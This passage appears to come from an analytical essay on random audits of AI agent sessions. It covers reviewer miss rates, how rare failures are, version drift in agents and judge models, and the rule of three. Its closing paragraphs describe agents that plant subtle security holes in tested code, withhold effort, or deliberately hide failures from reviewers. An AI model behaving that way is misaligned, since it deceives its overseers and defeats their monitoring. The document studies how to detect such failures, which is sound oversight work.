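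Human reviewers also make mistakes, and the low-prevalence effect suggests that they will miss more failures in an audit than in a queue. Two annotators in *Catching One in Five* independently read the same 80 conversations. One marked 15 as defective and the other marked nine, including eight that both marked. In seven of their eight disagreements, one annotator had missed a real defect. If reviewers catch only 70% of the failures they read, each failure found in a 1% audit should count as about 143, not 100. Prediction-powered inference has the same weakness because it treats human labels as correct when it adjusts the machine's estimates.

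Some of this error is avoidable. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping and Caplin (2026) ran an experiment in which people on a labelling platform looked for abnormal cells in medical images. A fifth of the unlabelled images showed such cells. The researchers varied how often the cells appeared in practice images that came with feedback, and whether people gave a yes-or-no answer or a probability. They recommend including more positive cases in the feedback, asking for probabilities, and then adjusting those probabilities statistically. Failures in an audit of unflagged sessions would be about 2,000 times rarer than those cells, so it is uncertain how much, if at all, these methods would help there.

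If a developer replaces an agent every two months, an audit that takes a year will average over several versions. Auditing a few hundred sessions a week at least ensures that every version gets some coverage, and an organisation can combine the results from the weeks between two upgrades. The language model that acts as the judge also changes, so Dobi and colleagues fix its version where they can and retest it after every update. As with a new threshold, running the old and new judges on the same sessions keeps a team from mistaking a stricter judge for a worse agent.

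The hardest objection to random audits is that some failures leave no visible trace. An agent might leave a subtle security hole in code that passes every test, or withhold effort on a task without writing anything to suggest it. A reviewer who reads the transcript will pass such a session even if it was chosen at random. An audit therefore measures how often the system fails in ways that reviewers can recognise from the material they have. Leaving aside false alarms, the true base rate can be higher than this but not lower.

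Reviewers could catch more of these failures by running the agent's code, inspecting the project it changed, or returning a month later to see what broke. This is far too slow for a million sessions, but a team could do it for 100 chosen at random. If the team found no hidden failures, the true rate could still be up to 3% by the rule of three, a weak limit for severe failures but better than none. If a capable model deliberately hides its failures, even a thorough investigation might find nothing, and a larger sample wouldn't fix that.
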